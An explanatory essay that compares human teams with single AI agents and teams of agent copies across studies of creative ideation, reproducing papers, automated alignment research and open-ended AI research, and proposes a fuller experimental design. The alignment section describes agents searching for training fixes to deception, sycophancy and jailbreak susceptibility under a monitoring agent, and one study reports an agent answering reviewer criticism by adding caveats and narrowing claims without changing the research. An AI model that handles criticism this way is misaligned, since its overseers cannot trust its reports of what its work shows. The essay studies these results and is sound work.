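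Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, recruited 462 people, more than half of them students, who worked in 114 teams of three or six. Each team worked on three of six problems and had up to 12 minutes to agree on one idea for each. The problems included plastic waste, staff who keep resigning and an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". The human teams produced 341 usable ideas. AI teams, also of three or six members, produced 4,541 ideas for the same problems. Some AI teams consisted of copies of GPT-4.1 or o3, and others mixed three models.

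To hide differences in style, GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea in plain language and under 100 words. Five trained judges then rated the shuffled ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing which came from people. Hu and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied the two to get a creativity score:

| | Human teams | AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.309 | 0.532 |
| Usefulness | 0.569 | 0.583 |
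| Creativity | 0.151 | 0.297 |

The AI teams' lead came from novelty, since the small difference in usefulness could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues express the gap in creativity as a Cohen's d of 1.50:

d = (mean of AI teams − mean of human teams) / standard deviation

The standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group, is about 0.1 here, so the gap of 0.146 is about one and a half times that spread. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen AI idea scores higher than a randomly chosen human one 86% of the time. Psychologists call this ratio of gap to spread d, and usually consider 0.8 large.

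AI teams dominated the lists of best ideas largely because they supplied more than nine in ten of all the ideas. They produced all 60 of the ideas ranked in the top ten for creativity on the six problems, but they would have produced about 55 of them if source made no difference. They took 48 of the 60 places for novelty alone and 45 for usefulness alone, fewer than their share of the ideas would predict. Human teams rarely produced an idea that was both highly novel and highly useful.

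Most of the gap in creativity has nothing to do with teamwork, because single agents also scored far above the human teams:

| Model | One agent | Best AI team | Share of the team's lead over people that one agent already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.253 | 0.298 | 69% |
| o3, low reasoning effort | 0.289 | 0.345 | 71% |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 0.306 | 0.345 | 80% |

Working in a team raised the agents' scores by 13% to 19%. These figures may overstate the benefit because they come from the best of several team designs, chosen after the results were known, and because a team's discussion uses many more tokens than one agent's answer. When GPT-4.1 agents each proposed ideas and chose the one with the highest average rating, without discussion, they scored 0.212, less than a single agent. Every form of discussion produced a higher score than this. Discussion made much less difference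 for o3 at high effort, perhaps because the model already weighs alternatives when reasoning alone.

Without scores for people working alone, nobody can say whether the human teams gained more or less than this. Teamwork would have raised people's scores by 26% if one person would have scored 0.12, more than it did for any of the three models, but by almost nothing if one person would have scored 0.15. C2D3's *AI teams significantly outperform human teams at creative problem-solving*, an article from the Cambridge centre that helped fund the study, states that human teams are consistently better at such problems than individuals. But outperforming one person is an easy test for a team. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people who brainstorm separately and pool their ideas usually come up with more ideas than the same number of people brainstorming together.

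Hu and colleagues varied the size of both AI and human teams. When teams grew from three members to six, creativity scores fell from 0.280 to 0.271 (3%) for copies of GPT-4.1 and from 0.155 to 0.142 (8%) for people, but either drop could be due to chance. Human teams had 12 minutes regardless of size, so each member of a team of six had half as long to speak as each member of a team of three. Larger AI teams produced more novel but less useful ideas, while larger human teams tended to produce less novel but more useful ones.

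### Reproducing published studies

Checking someone else's results is closer to ordinary research. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams of about three. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected numbers from a social science paper, find errors in its code and propose further checks.

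| | Teams | Teams that reproduced the results |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 33 | 94% |
| People helped by ChatGPT | 35 | 91% |
| ChatGPT guided by people | 35 | 37% |

The people without AI also found significantly more major coding errors than either of the other groups.

No team of AI copies took part, although these results are sometimes read as a contest between human teams and AI teams. The AI-led teams were people passing material to a chatbot under strict rules, which Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) describe in an earlier version of the study, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*. They were not allowed to read the paper they were assessing, look at the data or study the code. They had to let ChatGPT try the analysis in its own Python environment first, although the original code was in Stata or R. They could run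 ChatGPT's code on their own computers only if that failed.

The models were already old when the results came out. The events ran from February to November 2024 and used GPT-4, then GPT-4o. Brodeur and colleagues call the AI-led result a likely lower bound on what AI can do. Later models run code themselves and do far better on similar work. CORE-Bench (Siegel et al., 2024) tests whether agents can reproduce computational studies from their code and data. The best score rose from about 21% with GPT-4o in September 2024 to about 95% with Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark. These scores measure an agent's ability, so they show that the 37% is out of date but provide no evidence about teams.

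The 94% also does not measure how well people coordinate. Team members could choose whether to work together or separately. The organisers had already reproduced every result with only minor changes, such as correcting file locations, so one competent person might have succeeded nearly as often as three. Finding coding errors would be a better test of teamwork, because members can read different parts of the code, but the comparison would require knowing how many errors one person finds in seven hours.

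### Agents and experts on alignment failures

The next comparison did use teams of copies, and on real research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour in small open models. They worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and a method's score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

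headroom closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half of its gap to 100%. The final score is the geometric mean across benchmarks, so it is zero if the method leaves even one benchmark unimproved.

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, using a literature survey that four other agents had written beforehand. Each copy worked in repeated cycles, starting each one with a fresh context and a file of notes on what it had already tried. It read the survey and a leaderboard of everyone's results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. After a monitoring agent approved the code, the copy trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics chip, and a separate program scored the result. The copy then posted the score and code to a forum, where the others could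 build on them.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test or revise it. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and found that the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures, passing it after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents working for that long cost around $130, at about $4 an hour each, compared with $1,200 for a researcher's eight hours, though the agents also needed chips for their experiments.

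Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because only the agents could learn from experiments. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure, while people contributed about four. If every method were equally good and scores varied only through measurement noise, the best of 150 would still land about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by luck, and the best of four about one. The agents' gains were not all luck, because their methods also worked on larger models and on benchmarks the agents had never seen. But much of their advantage over people could come from the number of attempts.

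To test whether the five agents benefited from sharing results on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard so that the agents couldn't see each other's results. After 150 methods, the separated agents had closed 17.1% of the headroom, compared with 23.3% for the connected team. Each condition had only one run. In another run, agents that lost internet access but kept the literature survey scored higher, at 29.4%. Losing the internet is unlikely to have helped them, so the six-point difference between the connected and separated agents may also be noise.

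Agents that started with different ideas still converged on similar methods. Chen and colleagues gave each agent in some five-agent teams a different researcher's idea for making a model resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards). At first, these teams spread their attempts over the equivalent of 3.7 equally popular types of method, compared with 2.8 for teams that started from one shared idea. The difference had disappeared after about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, both kinds of team were down to the equivalent of 1.3 types, and the teams with different starting ideas had done no better. A shared leaderboard may encourage this convergence, as full visibility did in Bakker's swarms, but nobody tried giving the agents different ideas and hiding their results from each other.

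The study could have compared teams directly by giving five human researchers the same chips, forum and 48 hours. Each person would have run far fewer experiments than each agent, but comparing the group with researchers working alone under otherwise identical conditions would have shown how much the forum helped them.

### How able the agents are

Chen and colleagues' agents could test an idea in half an hour and see a score. On research without such quick and reliable feedback, agents have done much worse. This evidence is about individual agents, whose ability limits what a team of them can achieve.

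Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempt achieved only 15% of that technique's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing.

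This comparison measures the models against a single human paper, chosen because its method worked. Many other researchers presumably looked for improvements and found none. If only one human project in ten produces a technique this good, nine in ten human teams would also fall well short in the same test. The models did worse than a published success, but how they compare with a typical research team remains unknown.

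*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also uses successful human work as the standard, which affects its comparison. The researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers, one about the personalities of language models and the other about detecting when data have changed. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the agent's two papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

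The problem was that the agents gave up on promising ideas after small, weak tests. In the run on personalities, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both runs ended with more than half of the money for model use unspent. The agents could handle the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired failing computers and wrote complete papers, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions on this point had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

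Part of the work resembled teamwork, because the main agent could delegate tasks to other agents and send its draft to a reviewing agent, a fresh copy that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The main agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of changing the research. The reviewer had mixed its important criticisms with many minor points, and the main agent gave them all similar weight. A human author might do the same with a long referee report, but the experiment did not measure how often this happens.

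More copies might not have rescued these projects, because the same weaknesses appeared in all five runs, two of which were trials. Extra runs help more when each one fails for a different reason. The weaknesses also appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which uses several agents. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers to the questions, which may have made them harsher, though they had little doubt about the outcome.

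### Filling all four cells

The studies cover the four measurements as follows:

| Task | One person | Human team | One agent | Agent team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative ideas | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reproducing papers | No | Yes | Only with people guiding it | No |
| Reducing alignment failures | Ideas without experiments | No | No | Yes |
| Inventing a training method | No | One published success | Yes | No |
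| Open-ended AI research | No | Original papers, not graded alongside | Yes, with helpers | No separate test |

A complete version needs a task that one worker can finish alone, given enough time. Researchers would set a standard, such as a certain improvement in a small language model, and record how long each worker or team takes to reach it. For a team of N,

team efficiency = time for one worker / (N × time for the team)

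Suppose a task takes one person 60 hours and a team of five people 20 hours, while it takes one agent 10 hours and a team of five agents 5 hours. The human team's efficiency is 60 / (5 × 20) = 60%, and the agent team's is 10 / (5 × 5) = 40%. The agent team finishes four times as fast but loses a larger share of its time to coordination. Hu and colleagues' scores don't allow this calculation even for the agents, because creativity ratings can't be summed (three ideas rated 0.3 are not worth one rated 0.9).

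The researchers should randomly assign people to work alone or in a team, because otherwise the more sociable and perhaps more able ones may end up in teams. A fifth group on each side would also help. It would have as many workers as the team, but they would never communicate, and only their best result would count. Comparing this group with the team would separate the benefit of talking from the benefit of making more attempts, which the alignment study could not do reliably with one run per condition. The researchers should also separately count time spent waiting for experiments.

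Paying people would account for most of the cost of such a comparison. If completion times typically vary by 40% from one person or team to the next, testing 30 individuals and 30 teams of five would put the human efficiency in the example between about 48% and 72%. Those people would work 4,800 hours in total and cost $720,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. The same number of agent runs would take 1,050 agent-hours and cost about $4,200 at $4 an hour, excluding the cost of any chips.

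Researchers could start more cheaply by reusing experiments that already have human results. In *The Task Space*, people worked alone or in groups of three or six, so researchers could give the same tasks to single copies of a model and to groups of three and six copies. Li and colleagues' hidden profile experiment came close to the full design, but it tested only a single decision after a short chat. Testing a research task that lasts several days would still require new human participants, including some willing to do the whole task alone.
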